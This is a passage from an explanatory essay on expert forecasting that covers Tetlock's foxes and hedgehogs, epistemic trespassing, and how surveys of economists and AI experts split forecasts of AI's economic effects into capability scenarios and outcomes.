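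There is a large difference between two types of expert that doesn't show in the averages. Tetlock called them foxes and hedgehogs, after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who quoted an ancient Greek line about the fox that knows many things and the hedgehog that knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain events in many fields with a single theory and often call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes use several theories, look for evidence against their own view, and are willing to say "maybe".

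The hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rules too. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variance in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' predictions explained less than 7%. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no such difference to accuracy.

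Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. This may be why specialists as a whole had so little advantage, since the hedgehogs' losses would partly cancel the foxes' gains. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. LeCompte suggests this may be because their theory becomes less accurate the further ahead they apply it, and because they become less flexible the more they know.

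Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their minds after a result with how much Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, required. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs made 19%. After a correct one, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 90% chance, while the rival theory gives it 30%. The event happens the first time but not the second. By Bayes' theorem, the expert should end up 63% sure of the theory. If they update by the averages Tetlock found, a fox ends up 65% sure and a hedgehog 83%, which is more confident than the hedgehog was at the start.

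Open-mindedness also has a drawback. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine detailed scenarios, they then rated those scenarios as more likely, and foxes did so more than hedgehogs. Some experts gave alternative outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Limited evidence suggests that the exercise made their forecasts less accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast, about AI or anything else, that someone makes just after reading a vivid story about the future.

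### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The book's main results covered forecasts of up to five years, but Tetlock had also asked a small group about the next 10 and 25 years. The last of those forecast periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts. In 1988, 13 people forecast which of 21 countries and groups would declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a slightly different list, and also forecast whether 40 borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

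Three countries joined the declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but had not declared itself a nuclear power. Nine of the 40 borders changed, including the one between Russia and Ukraine. The table gives average probabilities for the 25-year questions and Brier scores for all three horizons together.

| Topic | Who answered | Chance given to changes that happened | Chance given to changes that didn't | Brier score |
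|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.034 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 52% | 13% | 0.057 |
| Borders | Specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.097 |
| Borders | Others | 41% | 14% | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists' probabilities better distinguished the countries that got the bomb from those that didn't. This skill, called discrimination, took 0.046 off their Brier score and 0.023 off the others'. It accounted for nearly all of the specialists' advantage, because both groups were well calibrated. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They also exaggerated the danger less than the others did, although the researchers had expected specialists to overstate it because they study it.

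Specialists forecast border changes slightly less accurately than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than a rule that gave every border the same probability of changing, set to the share that actually changed. This suggests that people in both groups could forecast border changes to some extent.

These results come from very few people and depend on few events. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. Nine counted as border specialists. More than half of the nuclear specialists' lead comes from India, Pakistan and North Korea, by a calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. The researchers' statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests settled several of these at once, so the evidence is weaker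 than the test suggests.

The answer scale was also coarse, with steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told participants to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding barely affects the Brier scores, because someone who says 0% when the true chance is 4% loses only 0.0016 on average. But a zero could mean 4% or one in a million, so the study can't show whether specialists are good at telling small risks apart. Disputes about human extinction through AI are largely about such differences.

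The specialists stayed ahead on the nuclear questions under three definitions of a hard case. The researchers tried these definitions to address the objection that the questions were too easy, since any newspaper reader could rule out Sweden or Brazil. They first counted only the three new nuclear powers as hard cases, then added Iran, and then added Iraq, Syria and Libya. The specialists would also have stayed ahead if Iran had built a bomb before 2022.

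The nuclear specialists' success on a related question depended much more on how history turned out. In 1997, they gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had started in those ten years, their average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40% and 42%, so it matters little which group a reader trusts there.

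### Why knowledge paid on one topic

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind nuclear weapons is better developed than the science of borders. Building a bomb takes the same physics everywhere, and it leaves traces such as reactors and enrichment plants. They think a forecaster may need to answer only a few questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, force or economic help could persuade it to stop.

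One participant in 1997 reasoned in much this way, writing that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was five to ten years away, and that Israel and the United States would make it hard for countries in the Middle East to build a bomb. Judging from the forecasts, most of the specialists seem to have reasoned this way, while most of the others did not.

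Border specialists knew a lot of history too, but border changes have no early sign comparable to a reactor. A secession can depend on a close referendum, a civil war or a neighbour's decision to send troops. Errors also grew 2.5 times as fast with each additional year in border forecasts as in nuclear ones. Still, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and two topics are too few to test it. Poor working conditions are a less likely explanation, because the nuclear specialists did well with only about an hour for their questions, or roughly a minute per country and period at most.

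### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The most widely repeated evidence against specialists comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a tournament set up in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five teams forecast world events, and Tetlock's, which recruited thousands of volunteers, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that on more than 200 questions, the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams with each other.

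Someone then leaked a comparison with professional analysts to a newspaper columnist, which led to the claim that superforecasters beat analysts who had access to classified information by 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb checked this claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The claim goes back to a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the project's forecasts on 139 questions with those of a prediction market where intelligence analysts traded contracts.

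The method that beat the analysts' market drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin first described the result as being about superforecasters alone, but corrected their review after a reader objected. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed the reader was right.

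The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The winning method gave more weight to volunteers with better records, more expertise and certain psychological traits, then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts had only their market, which seems to have had little trading. When the volunteers also used a market, the two groups did about equally well. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

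The method of combining forecasts can make a large difference to a group's score. Suppose a group's average forecast for each of a set of events is 70%, and 85% of them happen. The group's Brier score is 0.15. If a statistician has learned from past questions to adjust the group's 70% to 85%, the score falls to 0.1275, a 15% improvement, although nobody in the group knows any more than before.

A tie is still a good result for volunteers without access to classified reports, but it doesn't show that generalists match specialists. Analysts specialise, and the market let them forecast whatever they liked, so an analyst who studies the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The analysts had also chosen to take part, and in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), the psychologist David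 Mandel points out that such analysts may be better with numbers than their colleagues and that they get clear feedback on their forecasts.

Most analysts deliver their judgements in written reports, which are even harder to score. Researchers have asked other analysts to estimate the probabilities these reports imply, but the resulting scores reflect the reader at least as much as the author. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader, and readers who forecast well themselves also got good scores for the reports.

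### Pandemics and social trends

Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compare practised forecasters with specialists. In the study they considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only an unpublished extension of another health study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better.

Experts do better when compared with the general public. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 lay people in April 2020 to make four predictions about COVID-19 for the rest of the year. The experts, who included epidemiologists and statisticians, were more accurate and better calibrated than the lay people, even the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test.

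The experts were still far too confident. On average, only 1.8 of their four 75% ranges contained the answer, when three should have. They also badly underestimated how large the pandemic would become. A minister choosing between the two groups should have listened to the epidemiologists, but planned for outcomes well outside their ranges.

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) describes two tournaments, the first with 86 teams and the second with 120, in which social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, month by month for up to a year. On average, they did no better than simple statistical rules or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had studied the topic in question, used simpler models and relied on past data.

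### Whether the results carry over to AI

People who trust superforecasters on AI argue that a forecaster can predict a system's progress without being able to build it. Superforecasters can read the same papers and expert surveys as everyone else, and they have practice in judging how much weight to give them. Many AI forecasts, such as one that AI will bring down a government, are partly political, and machine-learning researchers have no advantage in predicting politics.

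The other side thinks politics is unusually easy for outsiders. Most adults have followed elections and wars for decades, so they roughly understand how governments behave, and they can look up how often similar events have happened. But few people understand how AI developers train their models, and it is much less clear which past events resemble advanced AI. Leech and Yagudin tentatively suggest, with 40% confidence, using machine-learning specialists who are keen on forecasting, since predicting what larger models will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work.

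The nuclear results count against the first argument, at least for technical questions. The generalists of 1997 could have read what proliferation experts wrote, but their forecasts were still clearly worse. Using expert opinion well is hard because experts disagree and an outsider has to decide whom to believe. If one researcher says a training method has reached its limits and another says it needs better data, a long record of forecasting elections is little help in choosing between them.

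The second argument shows that AI is hard for outsiders to understand, but not that insiders can predict it. Nuclear specialists could work from established physics, whereas many AI timeline forecasts rest on extending a trend, which a generalist could do just as well. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists gave higher chances than superforecasters to the AI advances that later happened, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate.

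Both arguments suit some AI questions better than others. Specialists probably have a real advantage on technical questions, such as whether a new training method will work on larger models. The question of whether a parliament will restrict the method's use is much closer to those in Tetlock's book, on which a careful newspaper reader did about as well as a professor. Forecasting tournaments can also identify accurate specialists. One reader of Leech and Yagudin's review thought tournaments were better used for this than for trying to beat experts, because a doctorate is a poor guide to who forecasts well.

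### When specialist knowledge helps

Specialists need feedback to learn which parts of their knowledge help them predict. Gardner and Tetlock name weather forecasters as one of the best-calibrated professions, along with professional bridge players. A weather forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain and finds out the next day whether it rained, thousands of times in a career. But weather forecasts are this accurate only a few days ahead, and Gardner and Tetlock compare forecasts for more than a week ahead to a coin flip.

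The causes at work also have to stay the same. The nuclear specialists had little feedback, since new nuclear powers appear only every decade or so, but the requirements for a bomb barely changed between 1988 and 2022. Political pundits could check their forecasts after every election, but the next election had new candidates and new issues, and the hedgehogs among them learned little from their mistakes anyway. Stable causes can therefore partly make up for scarce feedback, while frequent feedback is much less useful when the causes change.

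An AI researcher who forecasts next year's benchmark scores has quick feedback and fairly stable causes. The same researcher has neither when forecasting unemployment in 2040, because the result is years away and AI may by then have changed how firms hire and what governments pay for. If the researcher is also a hedgehog who relies on one theory of intelligence to answer both questions, the evidence from politics suggests giving the unemployment forecast less weight than a well-read outsider's.

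## Experts who answer questions outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. An AI researcher who confidently forecasts unemployment in 2040 may be trespassing in this sense. Ballantyne's main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, a winner of two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When researchers tested this and found no such effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

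### What a trespasser lacks

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university subject. Experts in a field have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. They can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although later physicists rejected many of his views.

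Experts who answer questions outside their field can lack the relevant evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both. An AI researcher who is excellent at statistics still lacks evidence if she has never looked at how firms hired after earlier technologies arrived. If she downloads the data but can't separate the effect of a new technology from that of a recession, she lacks the skills.

This is hard to avoid because many questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. To explain the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A palaeontologist who answers that question hasn't left her field as Pauling did, but her answer still depends on knowledge she may not have. Ballantyne therefore thinks that ordinary researchers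 trespass often, usually without noticing.

### Why trespassers should be less confident

Suppose a researcher is confident in her answer to a hybrid question but knows that she lacks relevant evidence or skills from another field. Judging without them is unreliable, so she has a reason to lower her confidence unless she has a good defence. That reason concerns how she reached her answer, which may still be true.

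Ballantyne accepts that people need not check everything. A mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault can skip a second test that takes hours. An expert who trespasses on another field is in a different position, because she has accepted that the question is hybrid, meaning that it draws on more than one field. That gives her a reason to doubt that her own field's methods are enough. Ballantyne is also willing to let people investigate other fields, and objects only to their holding confident opinions there.

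He considers three defences:

- **The other field has nothing relevant to offer.** This works against astrology. It rarely works against a serious field, because showing that a field is worthless usually takes a good knowledge of it.
- **My own evidence settles the question.** The trespasser then has to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.
- **My skills transfer.** Ballantyne expects this to be among the most common defences and spends the most time on it.

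Skills transfer between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to adjust. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling food in the street failed at similar sums on paper. In another study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, applying a habit that works in maths lessons to a question it didn't fit.

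Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, conclude that skills are less likely to transfer the further people move from their own field. Even when skills do transfer, people still lack the new field's evidence. Ballantyne also wants to see a record of good judgement in the new field, just as a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should be able to demonstrate it.

These experiments mostly tested children and students, so they provide little evidence of how much accuracy a scientist loses in a neighbouring field. In a more relevant study that Ballantyne cites, historians and high-school students interpreted documents from a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but the other historians beat the students. An expert outside their field may therefore do worse than a specialist but better than the public.

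Tetlock's study of political forecasts is a harder problem for Ballantyne, because experts did about as well outside their own fields as inside them. On such questions, forecasting outside one's field seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. But experts forecasting within their fields were overconfident too, so their results don't justify confidence in anyone else.

Ballantyne thinks most trespassers should either learn the other field or confine their confident answers to questions within their own. They can also make conditional claims, of the form "if economists are right about p, then q follows", or ask a colleague from the other field to test their answer. He admits that an outsider may not know whether the colleague's views are typical. An AI researcher who consults one economist could easily pick one who already agrees with her.

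### Three replies to Ballantyne

Ballantyne's argument is about what a trespasser is entitled to believe, while DiPaolo (2022) argues that trespassers do wrong by abusing their expert authority. Pauling's Nobel Prizes led people to give his medical claims more weight than they deserved, and most of his listeners couldn't check them. On this view, Pauling did wrong whether or not he realised he had left his field. It also explains why an uncle who makes claims about vitamins at dinner does less harm, since he has no such authority to abuse.

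A disclaimer may not be enough when experts answer questions outside their field. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness who testifies outside her field is still trespassing if she merely adds that she is not speaking as an expert. Outside court, listeners may not even know that a disclaimer is missing. Some of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* worried that the public can't tell when a scientist has moved beyond her expertise. The scientists also found it hard to say where one area of expertise ends and another begins.

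The philosopher Jamie Watson holds that experts are justified in crossing boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows, especially between closely related fields. For example, a blood specialist knows enough about cancer treatment to responsibly reject a cancer specialist's plan for a bone-marrow transplant when the patient can't absorb enough food to get through one. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that experts may query their neighbours' conclusions, but reserves the word "trespassing" for those who settle another field's question on their own reading of the evidence. Either way, the amount of overlap matters, and an AI researcher shares a lot of knowledge with a chip designer but very little with a diplomat.

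In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who decides the boundaries of a field. Ballantyne treats the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on religion, but Dawkins has made religion his main subject for at least a decade, and Smith sees no reason why the subject should belong to philosophers rather than to clergy or sociologists. Because experts mostly certify one another, a group can be accepted as the authority on a subject without having the knowledge it claims. Smith calls this "epistemic squatting" and accuses a school of macroeconomists of it. He says their models bore little resemblance to reality but kept their prestige until critics took the case to the public.

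Smith also thinks outsiders bring benefits that Ballantyne ignores, including new ideas. When researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make people more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear, each group had more novel ideas for the other two fields than for its own. Outsiders also give insiders competition, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasts. And they are freer to challenge a consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against official advice, and Smith thinks she probably saved many lives.

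Smith's successes and Ballantyne's failures are both hand-picked, so neither list shows how often experts are right outside their field. But other people could check most of Smith's successes fairly soon. Elections tested Silver's forecasts within months, and a new idea for safety gear can be tried on a building site. A confident forecast about 2040 can't be tested that way for years, so listeners could trust a mistaken outsider for much longer before finding out.

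### How a lay person can choose

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a lay person might use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and other experts' assessments of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Lay people usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no reply, the first probably knows more. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater can look more knowledgeable than a real expert, and that industry lobbyists have good reason to prepare.

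Agreement adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent. Let H be a claim and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. Goldman measures the evidence by how much more likely their beliefs are if H is true than if it is false:

Evidence from both = [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

Suppose each expert, judging alone, has a 60% chance of believing H if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 75% after hearing from X. What Y's agreement adds depends on how Y reached it:

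| How Y reached her view | Y's factor | Reader's probability for H |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of X | 3 | 90% |
| Copied X half the time, otherwise judged alone | 1.33 | 80% |
| Always copies X | 1 | 75% |

Coady says in *When experts disagree* that agreement can have some value even when it isn't independent. For example, if a follower chose whom to copy because of that person's good record, her choice may be some evidence about the record.

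Credentials show that other experts judged someone competent, but a lay person then has to trust those experts. Levy adds that in long-running disputes both sides usually have people with excellent credentials. An expert's conflicts of interest are easier to find out about and can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see.

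Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may be able to judge later a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such dates right must know something that the rest of us don't.

Levy doubts that Goldman's tests help where people most need them. During the pandemic, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harm done by lockdowns. To judge who was right, a lay person would have to know how many people an economic slump kills, and researchers still disagree about how many the 2008 recession killed. Levy concludes that lay people who apply the tests to a lasting dispute are acting much like experts who trespass outside their field, because applying the tests takes expertise.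 In practice, he thinks, people use them to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones.

His objection is strong for disputes in which the two sides can't agree on what counts as success. It is weaker for forecasts with a clear question and a closing date, because a reader can look up the result without understanding how anyone predicted it. Some forecasts about AI are of this kind and others are not:

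| Evidence | Next year's benchmark scores | Whether rival states will restrain AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Public, but technical | Public, with both technical and political premises |
| Agreement | Surveys exist, but many respondents rely on the same published results | Opinions are easy to count, but most people know only part of the subject |
| Credentials | Research in machine learning is relevant | Each credential covers part of the question |
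| Interests | Employer and shares are often known | Companies and governments both have a stake |
| Track record | Available within a year | None on this question; arms control is the nearest substitute |

### One researcher, two forecasts

Hana, an invented AI researcher, gives a 90% chance that the best score on a programming benchmark will pass 80% next year. She also gives a 97% chance that the United States and China will not agree to binding limits on advanced AI by 2035. She argues that whichever country stops will fall behind, so neither will stop.

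Hana's benchmark forecast is close to the centre of her field. She knows the recent scores, understands which methods produced them, and will learn within a year whether she was right. She could still be wrong, as LEAP's experts were about a programming benchmark in late 2025. So a lay person who has established that Hana is forecasting within her field still needs to look at her track record.

Her forecast about the two countries involves technical questions, such as whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. It also involves questions about how leaders judge threats, what their militaries and companies would accept, and how past rivals came to trust each other's promises.

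Hana could defend herself by citing Tetlock's results as evidence that political science has nothing useful to add. This is her best defence, since Levy accepts that a bad record across a whole field is a reason to discount it. But the specialists in Tetlock's study did well at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, which is one of the closest parallels. And even if political scientists can't predict such things, that gives her no reason to think she can.

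Her own argument does not settle the question either, because it assumes that each government would rather race than accept a limit that binds both. Whether leaders have that preference is a political matter. The United States and the Soviet Union feared falling behind each other and still signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons.

If Hana says her skills transfer, the sheep and goats are a useful warning. She is good at extending trends, and she may treat the past few years of competition between the two countries as another trend to extend. Unlike a training curve, that competition can change because of an election or because a minister reads a forecast about it.

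A diplomat who gave a 97% chance that the two countries *will* agree, because rivals reached agreements on nuclear weapons, would also be trespassing. The nuclear precedent is weaker than he thinks if training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, which satellites could count. He would need someone like Hana to tell him whether they are.

### When nobody is inside the field

Probably no one is an expert on Hana's second question in Ballantyne's sense. Arms-control specialists probably come closest, but they have worked on weapons that governments own and can count, whereas private companies develop much of the most advanced AI. A person could learn both subjects and still lack evidence, because no rival states have yet faced this choice with AI systems as capable as those Hana expects. Ballantyne lists nuclear arms control itself among the "wicked problems" on which researchers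 should presume they can't yet give confident answers.

Since the field has no experts, the diplomat can't dismiss Hana simply because she trained in computer science. He has to say what she got wrong. Smith's case for outsiders is strong here, as there is no established body of knowledge for them to ignore. But the lack of experts also means that neither Hana's doctorate nor the diplomat's career justifies an extreme probability.

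This doesn't mean that every answer should be 50%. Ballantyne leaves open how far a trespasser should lower her confidence, but the formula from Ord and his co-authors for arguments that may be flawed gives one way to work it out. Suppose Hana decides, after talking to people who have negotiated treaties, that her argument is only 60% likely to be sound. Without it, she would still give an 80% chance of no agreement, because binding limits between rivals are hard to negotiate. Her forecast becomes

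0.97 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.4 ≈ 0.90

The chance of an agreement has risen from 3% to 10%. A government that had ignored the possibility might now think it worth funding research into how inspectors could verify a limit.

Some people without full expertise are also better placed than others to answer a question. A lay reader can ask Hana whom she consulted from the other fields, whether any of them disagreed, and what she changed in response. The reader needs no technical knowledge to follow her answers, but can't be sure that she chose her advisers well. Hana can also state what she knows as a conditional claim, such as how likely inspectors would be to detect a secret training run if both governments let them into their data centres. Someone who has studied governments can then estimate how likely they are to let the inspectors in.

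## From AI capabilities to economic and political outcomes

Forecasts about jobs or governments can be split in the same way as Hana's treaty forecast, with AI researchers estimating how fast AI will progress and people who study economies or politics estimating what would follow. This formula, which has the same form as the one from Ord and his co-authors, puts the two parts back together:

P(outcome) = P(scenario 1) × P(outcome | scenario 1) + P(scenario 2) × P(outcome | scenario 2) + …

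The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

Ingrid and Jamal, two invented forecasters, disagree about whether unemployment in the United States will reach 15% by 2040. Ingrid puts the chance of rapid AI progress at 40%, and the chance of unemployment that high if it happens at 50%. Jamal puts these chances at 14% and 10%. Both think that without rapid progress, the chance of 15% unemployment is 5%.

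Ingrid: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 23%

Jamal: 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.05 = 5.7%

Mixing their views shows where the disagreement comes from:

| | Ingrid's view of the effects (50%) | Jamal's view of the effects (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid's timeline (40%) | 23% | 7% |
| Jamal's timeline (14%) | 11.3% | 5.7% |

If Ingrid accepted Jamal's timeline, her forecast would fall by about half, to 11.3%. If she kept her timeline but accepted his view of AI's effects, it would fall further, to 7%. So they disagree more about economics than about AI. A string of AI breakthroughs would barely change Jamal's forecast, because even accepting Ingrid's timeline would raise it by only 1.3 percentage points. Good evidence about how firms respond to automation could change it several times as much.

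The method works only if the scenarios describe what AI can do without specifying its effects. Someone who defines rapid progress as "AI that replaces most office workers" has already assumed much of the effect on unemployment.

### What economists and AI experts expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to split their forecasts for the US economy in this way. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered. The survey took eight hours on average, which may help explain why only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the study's list of famous economists, which included Nobel Prize winners.

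In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human at the task. According to the instructions given to respondents, regulation or social norms could still delay the use of such a capability.

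Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public had similar expectations about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the average chance of moderate or rapid progress was 61% among economists, 62% among AI experts, 59% among the public and 55% among superforecasters. Economists put the chance of rapid progress alone at 14% on average.

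Yet the economists' median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5%, barely above the recent 2.4%. This looks odd beside a 61% chance of substantial AI progress, but it follows from what they expect in each scenario. Their medians were 2.0% growth with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

By these figures, even an economist certain of rapid progress would forecast growth of only 3.3%. In their written explanations, economists most often argued that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

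Economists and AI experts differed more about 2050. These are their median forecasts if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid:

| | Recent figure | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 55% | 54% |
| Share of output paid to workers | 55.5% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
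| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 80% | 80% |

The AI experts expect much faster growth than the economists do, but with a smaller share going to workers and a lower income for the typical household. No group's median forecast comes near the 30% annual growth that some researchers consider possible. The changes the economists forecast are large by recent standards but have precedents. For example, the richest tenth of Americans last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

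The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so it can be as low as 6% even when far fewer adults have jobs. The economists' median forecasts imply that about 52% of adults would have jobs (55% in the labour force × 94% of those employed), and the AI experts' imply about 50%, compared with 60% in early 2025. Both groups therefore expect a large fall in employment, and they differ less than their unemployment forecasts of 6% and 8% suggest.

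AI would cause only part of this fall, because the population is also ageing. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's share by comparing scenarios. Economists expect 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. The difference of 4.2 points, multiplied by about 270 million adults, is 11 million people, which the paper rounds to 10 million. This estimate leaves out any jobs that AI would eliminate even if progress were slow.

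### Where the disagreement comes from

If two economists forecast different growth rates for 2030, they may disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what an economy does with it. To find out which matters more, Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' probability distributions and divided the variance of the result into four parts:

| Part of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
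|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' stated uncertainty. By contrast, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the variation, though on different questions.

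If we set uncertainty aside and compare only the two kinds of disagreement, disagreement about effects makes up 16.1 of the remaining 16.4 points, or 98%, for growth in 2030. The AI experts show the same pattern. Their disagreement about effects accounts for 62% of all variance in their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, so they agree with each other even less than the economists do.

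The 0.3% doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The share is so small because of how the method calculates it:

Disagreement about scenarios = variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress × (difference in average outcome between scenarios)²

If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, even large disagreements about its probability hardly affect the forecast. In an example in the paper's appendix, the method gives the opposite result. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to raise growth from about 2% to 8%, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects it to raise growth to 6%. Disagreement about scenarios then makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects makes up 3%. So the survey result depends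 on most of the economists believing that rapid AI progress would change growth only modestly by 2030.

The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its effects. Respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so the researchers had to derive a combined "slow or moderate" scenario from those answers. An economist who expects slow progress will forecast lower growth in that combined scenario than one who expects moderate progress. But 5.6 points of the 16.1% come from the rapid scenario, where this problem doesn't arise. That is still nearly twenty times the 0.3%, so the main conclusion holds for growth.

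Some people's answers could not all be true. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 50% chance and put the standard deviation of growth at 3 percentage points in that scenario, but at only 2 points overall. The variances are then 9 and 4. The rapid scenario alone contributes half of 9, or 4.5, which is more than the overall variance, so the other scenario would need a negative variance, which is impossible.

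The share of such contradictory answers among economists was 11–21%, depending on the question, according to the paper's text, but 6–16% according to an appendix table. Among the public it reached 42% on one question. The researchers left these answers out of the analysis, although a poorly fitting curve may have caused some of the contradictions. Such errors are most likely for people who give rapid progress a high probability and are very unsure what it would bring. Leaving out their answers may therefore make disagreement about AI progress look slightly less important than it is.

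### The case that the dispute is about AI

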